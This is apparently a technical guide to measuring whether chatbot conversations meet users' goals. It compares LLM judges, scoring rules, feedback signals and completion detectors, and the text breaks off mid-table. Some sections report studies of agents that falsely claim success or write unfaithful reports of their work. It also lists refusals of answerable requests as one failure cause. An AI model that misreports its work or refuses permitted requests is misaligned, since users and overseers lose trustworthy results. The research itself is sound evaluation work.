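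A middle category also makes the success rate depend on how partial completion is counted. Suppose a judge labels 600 of 1,000 conversations completed, 250 partially completed and 150 not completed. The success rate is 60% if partial completion counts as failure, 85% if it counts as success and 72.5% if it counts as half a success. Publishing the share in each category avoids having to choose.

Giving each conversation a single label is practical for research on large samples. For its Economic Index report of January 2026, Anthropic had Claude answer the same set of questions about every sampled conversation, including whether it succeeded, and used the answers to study how success changes as tasks become more complex. Comparisons like this can be informative even if the judge labels too many conversations successful, as long as it overstates success equally for every group. Hicke and Tomlinson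 had reason to doubt that their own labels met this condition, because their judge tended to mark vague conversations incomplete.

### All of the goals or a share of them

When a user has several goals, the developer must also decide whether a conversation has to meet all of them to count as a success. Commercial and open-source testing tools differ on this, even when their evaluators have similar names.

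Strands Agents' *Goal success rate evaluator*, part of a toolkit for building and testing AI agents, uses a judge that infers the user's goals and answers yes only if the user had achieved all of them by the end of the session. In one of the documentation's examples, a user asks to book a flight from New York to Los Angeles, and the assistant lists the available flights and offers to book one. The answer is no because no flight was booked. This is strict but reasonable if the developer wants to know how many users leave with a ticket. It is less useful for finding faults, because an assistant should usually check before spending someone's money.

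Strands Agents also has an evaluator that scores partial completion from 0 to 1 and passes any score of 0.5 or higher. In its examples, a user wants to find a flight to Paris, book it and receive a confirmation. If the assistant finds flights but can't book one, the score is 0.4. If only the confirmation email fails, the score is 0.8, so the conversation passes here but fails the stricter evaluator. The judge estimates how much of the task is done rather than counting completed steps, which would give 0.33 and 0.67.

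DeepEval scores a conversation by the fraction of the user's intentions that were satisfied. Partial scores are useful for comparing versions of an assistant because they show progress before any conversation fully succeeds. They are harder to interpret as a measure of what users got. A conversation might score 40% when the user wanted to book a trip and got only a list of flights. The fraction also gives a minor request the same weight as the main one.

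Openlayer, another testing platform, has the judge infer the goal and score the session from 0 to 1 on four criteria: whether the assistant identified the user's intent, whether it fully resolved the goal, whether the session reached a satisfying conclusion, and whether the user showed signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or no repeated requests. The score therefore mixes success with satisfaction. In the job conversation, the assistant resolved the goal, but the user had to correct the assistant and left without thanking it. A developer who saw a middling score couldn't tell whether the user never got the letter or just didn't say thanks. A separate Openlayer test, *Session conversation completeness*, also checks that every follow-up question and side topic received an answer.

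Arize's evaluator checks whether the assistant finished every active request but, by design, not whether the answers were correct. It would therefore label the conversation complete even for the user who received the wrong tax deadline. This keeps the label simple, but a developer who reports it as a success rate also needs to check accuracy.

Developers can avoid some of these ambiguities in tests by stating what success requires. In April, Strands Agents (2026) added a mode in which a person writes the criteria beforehand and the judge checks those instead of inferring goals. For example, one criterion might be that the assistant confirmed the destination and the date.

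### Requiring every turn to be free of error

Piskala and colleagues use a much stricter rule for AIDA, the workplace chatbot at Amazon. A goal succeeds only if every turn in it succeeds, and a turn fails if the reply is incorrect, irrelevant or otherwise unsatisfactory. The goal success rate is then the share of goals that succeed:

goal success rate = (1/K) × Σ 1[every turn in goal k succeeded] × 100%

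K is the total number of goals across all conversations. The bracket is 1 if every turn for a goal succeeded and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the successful goals.

In a sample of 1,915 goals, 1,488 succeeded, or 77.7%. Among goals that took two or more turns, the rate was 66%. The judge also gives each failed turn one of seven causes, and a failed goal takes the cause of its earliest failed turn. Piskala and colleagues report counts for five causes, which leaves 17 failed goals for the other two:

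| Cause | What went wrong | Failed goals |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | The assistant found no relevant documents | 164 |
| Language understanding | It misread the request or its context | 116 |
| Incorrect retrieval | It found documents that lacked the answer | 70 |
| System error | The reply timed out or broke off | 43 |
| Refusal | It refused a request it should have answered | 17 |
| Incorrect routing | The request went to the wrong part of the system | 17 with the next row |
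| Unsupported request | The assistant isn't built to do this | 17 with the previous row |

A breakdown like this is the best argument for the strict rule. If developers know that 164 goals failed because the assistant found no documents, and not only that the success rate was 77.7%, they can see that they should probably work on the search system first.

Piskala and colleagues record the earliest failure as the cause because they assume that the first breakdown does the most damage. But if a reply times out and the assistant misunderstands the question when the user resends it, the recorded cause is a system error, even though the misunderstanding left the user without an answer. The list of causes also has no category for a reply that the assistant made up, or for the wrong job title in turn 5 of the job conversation, where the assistant had all the information it needed.

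Developers who reuse the published prompt should check its codes, because it numbers the causes differently from the paper's definitions. The paper defines E4 as a failure to find documents, but the prompt uses it for a misunderstanding. Using names instead of numbers would prevent a mix-up.

One objection to the every-turn rule is that it labels a conversation a failure even if the user got help on the second try. Piskala and colleagues accept this, arguing that the user "had to work through a failed response along the way". They want the measure to reward conversations that go smoothly from the first reply.

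This is a good reason if the aim is to find faults. But the result is then the share of goals handled without error, so 77.7% doesn't mean that 22.3% of employees' goals went unmet. If an assistant gets better at recovering from its mistakes, more users get what they want, but the score stays the same because the rule marks a goal as failed at the first mistake.

The rule also makes longer goals more likely to fail, even if the replies are equally good. Suppose every reply has an 81% chance of being right. A one-turn goal then succeeds 81% of the time, a two-turn goal 66% (0.81 × 0.81), and a five-turn goal 35%. Piskala and colleagues interpret their 66% success rate for multi-turn goals as evidence that complexity raises the risk of failure. It may well do so, but two-turn goals could produce the same rate without any decline in the quality of replies. This also affects the overall rate,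 because the researchers deliberately included extra long conversations in their sample.

Results under this rule also depend on how the judge divides the transcript into goals. If it adds a fourth goal to the job conversation at turn 2, because it reads the user as now asking whether they qualify, the result rises from 1 of 3 to 2 of 4. Turn 3 is also debatable, because the user hadn't yet named their city. A judge that counts the reply as a success for this reason would give 2 of 3.

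Piskala and colleagues give two sets of figures for AIDA's improvement. Their abstract reports a rise from 63% to 79% over six months, and the body of the paper reports one from 64% in February to 78% in April. The two periods may overlap, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. It attributes the improvement to new capabilities, such as better sources, newer models and clarifying questions. That is plausible, but employees may also have asked easier questions as they learned what AIDA could do.

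Developers can use both the every-turn and final-state rules by having the judge record separately whether every reply was right and whether the user got what they wanted by the end. In the job conversation, the user got what they wanted, but not every reply was right. Developers can count the goals with that combination to see how often the assistant recovers from a mistake.

### Voting among judges

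Piskala and colleagues label success and causes with the same three-model vote they use for goal boundaries. They prompt the models independently and have each reason step by step before it labels a conversation. They give Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, GPT-4 and Llama 4 as examples of models to use. When all three models disagree, human experts decide by following the company's written standards.

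As with boundaries, a separate vote on success or failure always produces a majority, so the experts would settle only disputes about causes. A developer who wants experts to review the doubtful cases could also send them every conversation on which the models split 2–1, though this would cost more. In a comparison with human experts, Piskala and colleagues found some disagreement in about a quarter of cases, so some labels are worth a second look.

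Voting helps most when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

There is evidence that judges do share mistakes. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested five models as judges on about 300 conversations from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In each conversation, the customer service agent had succeeded, failed and admitted it, or failed and claimed success. Advani measured how well each judge separated false claims of success from real successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best combination of judge and prompt scored 0.64, and many were close to 0.5. Giving the judges the full task specification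 didn't raise the best score.

All five judges also erred in the same direction, giving failed conversations lower failure scores when the agent claimed success than when it admitted the failure. Advani didn't test a vote, but a majority of these judges would probably make the same mistake. Piskala and colleagues suggest training a smaller, cheaper model on the labels that win the vote, but that model would learn any errors the judges share.

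A simple classifier may help more than another judge. Advani trained one on word patterns in conversations whose outcome was known. When it flagged 10% of conversations for human review, it caught 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, half of the conversations it flagged were false alarms. A classifier trained on airline conversations also did much worse on retail ones, and vice versa, so a developer would need labelled examples from their own product.

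### Checking what the assistant did

A judge can read a cover letter in the transcript, but when the user wants the assistant to take an action, the transcript may contain only the assistant's claim that it did so. Suppose the assistant in the job conversation could submit applications and ended by writing "I've sent your application". The transcript would be the same whether the application arrived or the employer's website rejected it. A judge that sees only the transcript must give both cases the same label, so it will be wrong about one of them, however capable it is.

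The agent falsely claimed success in 616 (36%) of the 1,730 failed τ²-bench conversations that Advani examined. The share was nearly half in the airline and retail tasks but 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Advani notes that other differences between the tasks might explain the gap.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues checked 435 reports that coding agents had written about their own work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one conversation, the agent said its change ensured that certain database tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same error, because the agent's code discarded every command that should have created the tables. A judge that checked only whether the agent had edited the code would have missed this failure.

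The judge therefore needs a record of the assistant's actions as well as the transcript. Assistants act through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as an instruction to issue a refund. The software returns a result that the user often doesn't see. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, describe a method developed at PayPal that uses these calls and results to reconstruct what the assistant changed:

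1. A written scenario gives the user's goal, the starting facts, such as the account balance, and the expected final state.
2. After each tool call, a language model works out the current state from the whole history up to that point. Starting from the history each time stops an early mistake from carrying over into every later state.
3. A call that only looks something up leaves the state unchanged. A call that should change something does so only if the tool's result shows that it worked.
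4. At the end, a judge compares the reconstructed state and the assistant's messages with the scenario. It labels the goal completed, not completed because of the user, or not completed because of the assistant.

Suppose a user with a balance of $450 asks the assistant to add $200. If the tool returns a success message, the reconstructed balance becomes $650. If it returns an error, the balance stays at $450, and the judge can see that the assistant is wrong if it tells the user the money has arrived.

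Chuang and colleagues call the result a proxy state because it is inferred by a model, whereas tests such as τ-bench use the final state of a real database. Inferring the state requires less programming. They note that AppWorld, a test that simulates everyday apps, took about 100,000 lines of code. But it also adds another model that can make mistakes, although the judge's decisions mostly matched those of human experts.

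The choice of judge also affected the success rates. When Chuang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge while GPT-5 ran the simulation, the rates for five assistants were between 5 and 12 percentage points lower than in the original setup, but their order stayed the same. This suggests the method is better for comparing assistants than for estimating how often any one of them succeeds.

Their scenarios are also invented, with goals written in advance. For ordinary conversations, a developer would first have to infer the goal, then decide what change it requires, and then look for that change in the tool results. The record makes the last step more reliable but doesn't help the judge infer the goal.

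A judge also has to use the record properly. Advani's judges did badly even though they could see the tool results in most of the tests. Yang and colleagues had better results with GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model. When they asked it to find false claims in a report and let it search the record, it scored about 80% on macro-F1, which averages F1 over faithful and unfaithful reports. When they also told it which kinds of claim to check and had it compare each one with the record, the score rose to 93%. The two studies' tasks are too different to compare directly, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a judge should check specific claims against specific evidence instead of giving a general impression.

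### Allowing the judge to answer "unknown"

Sometimes neither the transcript nor the record shows whether the conversation met the goal. In turn 4 of the job conversation, the assistant lists three junior roles in the user's city. If it found them through a search, the tool results would show them, but without tool results the roles might be real, out of date or invented. A judge that has to choose between success and failure must then guess, and confident wording from the assistant may lead it to choose success.

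Yang and colleagues have annotators label a claim faithful if the records support it, unfaithful if the records contradict it or it clearly goes beyond them, and unresolved if the evidence is missing or can't establish what happened. In another part of the study, on claims that users had challenged, 56 of 395 remained unresolved. They specify that the absence of a test isn't enough to call a claim unfaithful. The same principle is useful for labeling conversations, because a missing confirmation doesn't prove that an action failed.

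It also helps to distinguish well-supported successes from lucky ones. *EVIDENT* (2026), which tests agents that operate software through its screens, has one label for failure and three for success. In a true success, the agent completed the task, saw the necessary evidence and based its claims on it. The other two success labels are for completed tasks in which the agent didn't see the evidence or didn't base its claims on it. A developer might accept those for a restaurant suggestion but not for a bank transfer.

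An "unknown" label should have no numerical score. An AWS prompt for judging the logical coherence of individual replies likewise gives no score to those labeled "not applicable". Counting unknown conversations as failures would make an assistant look worse whenever its records were incomplete, and leaving them out without saying so can make it look better. If a judge labels 60 of 100 conversations successes, 20 failures and 20 unknown, the success rate is 75% among the 80 it could decide, but could be anywhere from 60% to 80% among all 100.

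Like "no concrete goal", the "unknown" label needs limits, so the judge should have to name the missing evidence that would settle whether the conversation met the goal. For the job conversation, that would be the search results behind the three roles. If the judge can't name any, it probably has enough evidence to decide. Developers can also use the judge's answers to choose what to start recording. If many of the unknown conversations lack search results, saving those results would let the judge decide more of them.

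## Using the user's reactions and the way the conversation ends

The user's reactions are evidence about success that doesn't depend on the judge's assessment of the answer. For example, a judge model that can't determine whether code works can still detect that the user came back with the same error message. The way a conversation ends is also evidence, since one that stops in the middle of a task probably didn't meet the user's goal. Both are easy to collect, but many conversations end without a reaction, and a failed conversation can end normally.

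### What users say after a reply

*Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (2024) concentrates on the clearest signs: the user thanks the assistant, says "that's wrong", or rephrases the question. Moving on to another question can also be a sign of satisfaction, but a weaker one, because a user who has given up on the first question may also move on.

Estimates of how often users give feedback depend on what researchers count. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations, and marked every user message after the first that contained feedback. In longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) looked for sentiment in programmers' messages to an assistant and found it in only about 8% of conversations. These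 figures don't contradict each other, because the first is a share of later messages in long conversations and the second is a share of conversations.

A signal that appears in 8% of conversations is still useful for finding examples, which is how *Reading Between the Lines* recommends using it. A developer with a million conversations could learn from about 80,000 of them, but would have no signal for the other 920,000.

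### Learning the signs of satisfaction from rated conversations

A developer could write a list of signs by hand, but users of a search assistant and users of a booking service may show satisfaction differently. In 2024, Lin and colleagues published SPUR, a method that has GPT-4 learn the signs from conversations that users have rated:

1. **Extract reasons.** GPT-4 reads a conversation with a thumbs up and lists up to three ways in which the user expressed satisfaction. It must rely on the text alone and can answer that there are none. For conversations with a thumbs down, it lists signs of dissatisfaction.
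2. **Summarize them into a rubric.** GPT-4 condenses a batch of 100 reasons into ten signs, adds these to the next batch and condenses again. It works in batches because the full set of reasons was too long for one prompt. At the end there are ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction.
3. **Score new conversations.** GPT-4 decides whether each of the 20 signs is present. If it is, GPT-4 gives it 1 to 10 points for how much it probably affects the user's overall satisfaction. An absent sign gets 0.

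The final score is a subtraction:

score = points for the ten signs of satisfaction − points for the ten signs of dissatisfaction

The score can range from −100 to 100. The scoring prompt instructs GPT-4 to evaluate what the user wrote and use the assistant's replies only as context.

The job conversation would probably score well on the rubric that SPUR learned for Bing Copilot. The user asks follow-up questions, shares personal details, accepts a suggestion, shows no frustration and corrects a mistake politely. Each of these counts as a sign of satisfaction worth 5 points, so the score would be 25. Pointing out an error counts as dissatisfaction only if the assistant doesn't acknowledge it. The positive score fits the outcome, but two of the reasons for it are odd. The personal detail was that the user wasn't qualified for the job in the first letter, and the correction was about a wrong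 job title in the second.

Some signs also overlap or conflict. A long conversation on several topics counts as satisfaction, but an abrupt change of topic counts as dissatisfaction. Other signs aren't really about the user's words, such as the assistant giving a vague or irrelevant answer, or the conversation ending suddenly without meeting the initial goal. To apply these, GPT-4 still has to assess the answer or the outcome.

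Lin and colleagues tested SPUR on 50,000 Bing Copilot conversations and three smaller collections of task-oriented conversations, including MultiWOZ. They used about 400 rated conversations to learn the Bing Copilot rubric and fewer than 100 for each of the others. These are F1 scores out of 100, weighted by how common each label is:

| Method | Bing Copilot | MultiWOZ | SGD | ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
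| SPUR | 75.4 | 59.0 | 72.6 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4 without a rubric | 68.3 | 53.6 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4 with two rated examples | 61.9 | 44.8 | 66.2 | 49.4 |
| Linear regression on embeddings | 73.3 | 29.1 | 39.4 | 33.6 |

SPUR came first on all four datasets, but its lead varied widely. On Bing Copilot it beat a simple regression by only two points. GPT-4 did worse with two rated examples than with none, apparently because it relied too heavily on those examples.

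The labels for the three smaller collections make those results hard to interpret. Other researchers had labeled satisfaction turn by turn, but Lin and colleagues needed one label per conversation. When a conversation contained both satisfied and dissatisfied turns, they cut it off at the first contradiction and kept the earlier label. A conversation that started badly and ended well was therefore cut to its bad start and labeled dissatisfied. As a result, the scores don't measure how SPUR handles an assistant that recovers from a mistake, as the one in the job conversation did.

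A rubric also works best on the product it came from. Learning a new rubric for each of the smaller collections raised F1 by 13% on average compared with using the Bing Copilot rubric. In the MultiWOZ rubric, signs of dissatisfaction include settling for a less preferred option and changing one's mind without a clear reason. But MultiWOZ briefs sometimes tell the tourist to do these things, as with the switch to British food. In those cases the sign reflects the script and which restaurants were available, and the assistant may have done everything right.

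Bing Copilot had already had more than five billion conversations, and running GPT-4 on every one was too expensive. Lin and colleagues therefore trained small classifiers to reproduce GPT-4's decisions on two of the signs, gratitude and negative feedback. The classifiers scored 0.975 and 0.916 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary sentiment classifier scored 0.85 and 0.74.

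They then ran both classifiers on the live product for a week and compared the results with thumbs ratings. Users gave more of their praise through the thumbs button and more of their complaints in writing, so a developer who counts only thumbs would probably overestimate how satisfied users were.

### Adapting the rubric to programming help

SPUR has little evidence to use when users don't react. *RUBICON* (Biyani, Bajpai et al., 2024) describes a programmer who asks an assistant about an error caused by a missing file. The assistant suggests some steps, the programmer asks which file is missing, and the assistant repeats the steps. The programmer never complains, so a rubric about the user's mood would detect almost nothing, even though the assistant didn't help.

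RUBICON keeps SPUR's basic approach but makes four changes:

- The prompts describe the task, here fixing an error in a program, and ask how both the user and the assistant helped or hindered it. They also include standards from linguistics for good conversation, such as relevance and clarity.
- GPT-4 builds up a large pool of possible signs instead of rewriting a list of ten.
- An algorithm picks the signs from the pool that best separate good conversations from bad ones in the training data.
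- GPT-4 rates each sign on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", instead of giving it up to 10 points.

One resulting sign is that the assistant repeats diagnostic steps without adding anything new. This catches the missing-file conversation, but it requires judging the answer, so RUBICON loses some of the independence that makes user reactions valuable.

Biyani and colleagues tested it on 100 real conversations with a debugging assistant for the programming language C#. Two of the researchers labeled each conversation by whether it gave the programmer concrete help, a closer measure of success than a thumbs rating. They agreed on 17 of the 20 conversations they labeled independently and called this almost perfect. But 85% is raw agreement, which doesn't correct for chance. Kappa would be roughly 0.70 if the two labels were about equally common.

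Half of the conversations were for training and half for testing. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that 25 of the 50 test conversations were helpful and 25 weren't, and make it possible to work out how many of each kind every rubric found:

| Rubric | Helpful found | Unhelpful found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot's, from SPUR | 22 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 70% |
| Bing Copilot's, edited by an engineer | 22 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 76% |
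| SPUR, trained on debugging | 19 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 58% |
| The same, with a five-point scale and debugging instructions | 21 of 25 | 19 of 25 | 80% |
| RUBICON | 24 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 76% |

RUBICON was much better than SPUR, but it missed 11 of the 25 unhelpful conversations, which are the ones a developer most needs to find. A version of Bing Copilot's 20 signs, with seven replaced by hand by an engineer, was slightly better than RUBICON at finding them. SPUR's own signs were also slightly better than RUBICON once GPT-4 rated them on a five-point scale with instructions about debugging. SPUR's poor result therefore came more from how GPT-4 scored the signs than from the signs themselves.

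RUBICON's clearest advantage is that it separates easy cases from doubtful ones. It gave 84% of conversations a score high or low enough to label with at least 90% precision, compared with 58% for the improved version of SPUR and 28% for the original. A developer could accept those labels and have a person review the rest. But the test set had only 50 conversations, so a difference of two or three conversations could easily be chance.

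### Good, bad and unknown reactions in ChatGPT

The largest published use of this kind of evidence, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), does not use a rubric. The study sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. GPT-5 checked the user's next message for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction with the reply, and labeled the interaction good, bad or unknown. It also received up to ten earlier messages and the two that followed. OpenAI published the prompts for the study's other classifiers, but not this one.

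The researchers chose single messages because, as the blog post *chatgpt really does offer mundane* explains, many people keep one never-ending conversation that jumps between topics. The result is a label for a reply, and it can differ from the label for the conversation. The job conversation shows how:

| Reply | What the user does next | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Senior letter | Mentions one year's experience | Unknown |
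| 2. The post needs five years | Asks what would suit them better | Unknown |
| 3. Roles in the wrong city | Names their city | Bad or unknown |
| 4. Three suitable roles | Asks for a letter for one of them | Good or unknown |
| 5. Letter with the wrong title | Points out the title | Bad |
| 6. Corrected letter | Leaves | Unknown |

The user's only unmistakable reaction is a complaint, even though they ended up with what they wanted. The last reply often completes the task, but no user message follows it.

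In late 2024, good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones, and by July 2025 they were more than four times as common. The ratio also varied by topic, from above 7 for self-expression, such as chatting or talking about relationships, to 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for making or analyzing images and other media. If we ignore the unknown interactions, about 88%, 73% and 63% of interactions in these topics were good, respectively.

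Better answers could explain the rise, but so could a change in what people used ChatGPT for. Technical help, which has a low ratio, fell from 12% of messages in July 2024 to around 5% a year later. Media requests, whose ratio is even lower, grew from 2% to just over 7%, which would have lowered the overall ratio. Chatterji and colleagues give the topic ratios only as averages for the whole period, which isn't enough to separate the two explanations. OpenAI has since released usage data that runs to December 2025, but none of the series covers interaction quality.

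The individual labels are also uncertain, because people disagree about how to read these reactions. Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifiers against human judgments of conversations from WildChat. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the paper, there were 149 conversations, and the annotators' agreement with each other on interaction quality had a kappa of only 0.13, barely better than chance. The kappa could be low partly because one label, "unknown", fits so many replies, but a kappa this low leaves no firm human standard to compare the model with.

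Labels this noisy can still support some comparisons between groups. Requests for information or advice got better reactions than requests to produce something, and Chatterji and colleagues found the same pattern in direct feedback from users. But the errors may well differ between other groups. People who ask for a picture often then ask for changes to it, and a classifier could label "make the sky darker" as a complaint or as ordinary collaboration.

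### Silence, thanks and complaints

A user who leaves without commenting may have what they need, may have given up, or may have left for an unrelated reason. SPUR's rubric for Bing Copilot can count this silence as either satisfaction or dissatisfaction, because it treats the absence of frustration as a sign of satisfaction and ignoring the assistant's questions and suggestions as a sign of dissatisfaction. OpenAI's "unknown" label is a more careful choice, but it leaves the outcomes of these conversations missing from the results.

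Suppose that in 1,000 conversations, 150 users say thanks, 50 complain and 800 do neither. The ratio of good to bad reactions is 3 to 1, as it was for ChatGPT in late 2024. Even if every thank-you marks a success and every complaint a failure, the success rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95%, depending on how many of the other 800 conversations succeeded. And if 50 of the satisfied users among those 800 start saying thanks, the ratio rises to 4 to 1 even though the assistant hasn't improved.

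Thanks can also be misleading. The user with the wrong tax deadline may be delighted, and the user with the unsorted invoices wrote "ok thanks". Thanks are better evidence of success when the user had a chance to check the answer. In another of Biyani and colleagues' examples, a programmer asks how to fix an error, gets some code and replies "thanks, that works". This is good evidence because the programmer appears to have run the code, whereas "Thanks, I'll try that" is mostly politeness. A judge that records reactions should distinguish users who report a result from users who are only being polite.

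Positive reactions depend on the request as well as the reply. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly lower in quality and more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The difference was small, but it is a reason not to treat praise as proof of a good conversation, especially if conversations that users liked will be used to train a model.

Complaints are usually more informative than thanks because users who complain tend to say what went wrong. But users may also complain when the assistant acted correctly, such as when it tells them a flight is full or refuses to write their exam essay.

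Reactions are therefore more useful as a check on the judge than as a replacement for it. If the judge labels a conversation a success but the user's last message is "that's still wrong", a person should review it. Developers can find these conflicts only if they record the reaction and the verdict in separate fields. The check won't catch an error such as a wrong tax deadline if the user doesn't notice it and the judge labels the conversation a success.

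### Whether the conversation reads as finished

The other kind of evidence doesn't need the user to react. A language model works by predicting what comes next in a text. After a finished conversation, the most likely continuation is nothing, but after an unfinished one it is another request or another attempt at the task. Soroka and colleagues, who also developed the method for grouping goals, use this to label conversations as complete or incomplete:

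1. The developer collects transcripts from a product and adds a special end marker after the last reply in each. Nobody has to label them.
2. The developer trains a small language model on these transcripts. Given everything up to the user's last message, the model learns to write the final reply followed by the marker.
3. To test a new conversation, the developer gives the model the whole transcript without a marker. If the model writes the marker, the conversation counts as complete. If it writes more turns, the conversation counts as incomplete.

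The method relies on the marker being more likely after a complete conversation than after an incomplete one:

P(end marker | complete conversation) > P(end marker | incomplete conversation)

If the job conversation had stopped after turn 4, the model might continue it with a request for a letter for one of the roles. These invented turns are useful in themselves because they suggest what the assistant still had to do. The model also takes little compute to run. Soroka and colleagues used versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and compared them with a 70-billion-parameter Llama serving as an ordinary judge.

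### The result on ordinary chats

The most relevant test uses real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Soroka and colleagues labeled 100 of them by hand. The small model matched their labels 74% of the time and the judge 43%. They considered these chats similar to text that language models have already learned from, so instead of training the small model for this test, they gave an existing 8-billion-parameter model a short prompt.

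An accuracy of 74% sounds much better than 43%, but its value depends on how many of the chats were complete. The paper doesn't give that share directly, but its other figures imply it. A method makes an error when it misses a complete chat or wrongly calls an incomplete one complete, so:

share complete × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1/precision − 1)] = 1 − accuracy

The small model has a recall of 0.85 and a precision of 0.79, so the part in square brackets is about 0.376. Dividing the model's error rate of 0.26 by this gives 0.69. The judge has a recall of 0.25, a precision of 0.77 and an error rate of 0.57, which also gives 0.69. About 69% of the chats were therefore complete, so always answering "complete" would have been right about 69% of the time.

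The same figures show how each method did on incomplete chats. Everything in the last column and the last row is derived in this way and approximate:

| Method | Accuracy | F1 | Complete chats found | Incomplete chats found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 74% | 0.82 | 85% | 49% |
| 70-billion-parameter judge | 43% | 0.38 | 25% | 83% |
| Always "complete" | 69% | 0.82 | 100% | 0% |

The small model is only five points more accurate than a program that ignores the conversation, which could be luck with only 100 chats, and its F1 score is no better. The judge did so badly mainly because it was too strict, labeling only about 22 of the 100 chats complete. A different prompt might have fixed much of that.

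The small model does seem to have learned something about which chats are incomplete. The average of its recall for complete and incomplete chats is about 0.67, compared with 0.54 for the judge and 0.50 for always answering "complete". When it called a chat incomplete, it was right about 59% of the time. The judge was right 33% of the time, hardly more than the 31% expected from picking chats at random. A developer could use the small model to choose conversations for review, but it missed half of the incomplete ones, so it shouldn't be the only source of a success rate.

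### Cut-off transcripts and real failures

The results look much stronger on conversations about specific tasks, where Soroka and colleagues did train the small model. These are the accuracies:

| Collection | Small model, trained | Small model, untrained | 70-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 91% | 80% | 95% |
| Online shopping | 92% | 66% | 92% |
| Databases and computer tasks | 98% | 52% | 97% |
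| Programming (Code-Feedback) | 47% | 59% | 53% |

Training clearly helped on the first three, and the small model roughly matched a judge almost nine times its size. When the researchers trained the insurance model without the marker, accuracy fell from 91% to 70%.

But almost all of the conversations in these collections were complete, so Soroka and colleagues made incomplete examples by cutting transcripts off after a randomly chosen turn. A transcript that stops halfway through an insurance application is easy to recognize, but real failures seldom look like that. The assistant may apologize and suggest phoning a helpline, or it may claim to have sent an application that never arrived, and both endings look natural. Advani's judges had trouble with this kind of false claim, and an end marker doesn't obviously help detect it. The high scores therefore show that the method can detect interruptions,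 but not that it can detect failures in general.

Cutting a transcript doesn't always make it incomplete, either. In Code-Feedback, the assistant often solves the programming problem in the first turn, and the user spends the rest of the conversation asking follow-up questions. Soroka and colleagues attribute the poor results to this, because another question is always plausible and the conversation has no clear end. The test counts a transcript cut after turn 1 as incomplete, though it may be complete if the assistant has already solved the problem. Some of the errors in the last row of the table could therefore be errors in the labels.

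The method also assumes that most of the conversations it learns from succeeded. Soroka and colleagues reason that developers would notice frequent failures without any special method. That is reasonable for a product as a whole, but the assumption needs to hold for each kind of request, because a product that usually works can still fail at one kind every time. If every refund request ends with the assistant telling the customer to phone a helpline, the model will learn that refund conversations end this way and label them complete. A developer can check for this by reading a few endings from each group of goals.

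The end marker, like the grouping method, works only if each conversation has a single goal. The Amazon employee's conversation could be marked as finished because the translation at the end went well, but the marker would not show whether the policy question was resolved. A developer therefore has to split the conversation by goal first, and a wrong boundary could make a finished goal look unfinished.

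## How often model labels match human annotators

A model judge can agree with a human annotator almost every time on tasks with written criteria, but may disagree half the time or more on open-ended chats with no stated goal. The quality of the judge explains only part of this difference, because people also disagree with each other about open-ended chats.

### A check on 300 open-ended chats

Hicke and Tomlinson checked their completion labels on conversations from WildChat. Their judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It labeled most conversations completed, so a random sample would have contained few of the other labels. They therefore drew 100 conversations from each of the judge's three labels. The two of them then labeled the conversations themselves without seeing the judge's answers. They could skip conversations that weren't in English, and both of them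 labeled 254:

| | Annotator 2: not completed | Annotator 2: partially completed | Annotator 2: completed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: not completed | 15 | 7 | 51 | 73 |
| Annotator 1: partially completed | 1 | 12 | 30 | 43 |
| Annotator 1: completed | 1 | 7 | 130 | 138 |
| Total | 17 | 26 | 211 | 254 |

They gave the same label to 15 + 12 + 130 = 157 conversations, or 62%. To find kappa with three labels, we multiply the two annotators' totals for each label and add up the results:

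expected agreement = (73 × 17 + 43 × 26 + 138 × 211) / 254² = 0.488

kappa = (0.618 − 0.488) / (1 − 0.488) = 0.25

This is low for two people who had designed the labels together. The judge's agreement with them was no better overall. These are its labels against those of annotator 1:

| | Annotator 1: not completed | Annotator 1: partially completed | Annotator 1: completed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
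| Judge: not completed | 55 | 13 | 25 | 93 |
| Judge: partially completed | 14 | 20 | 53 | 87 |
| Judge: completed | 6 | 12 | 60 | 78 |
| Total | 75 | 45 | 138 | 258 |

And these are its labels against those of annotator 2:

| | Annotator 2: not completed | Annotator 2: partially completed | Annotator 2: completed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: not completed | 13 | 8 | 77 | 98 |
| Judge: partially completed | 3 | 15 | 74 | 92 |
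| Judge: completed | 1 | 3 | 79 | 83 |
| Total | 17 | 26 | 230 | 273 |

The judge agreed with annotator 1 on 52% of conversations (kappa 0.29) and with annotator 2 on 39% (kappa 0.12). The two comparisons cover different numbers of conversations because the annotators skipped different ones.

The overall figures hide a large difference between the labels:

| Judge's label | Annotator 1 agreed | Annotator 2 agreed |
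|---|---|---|
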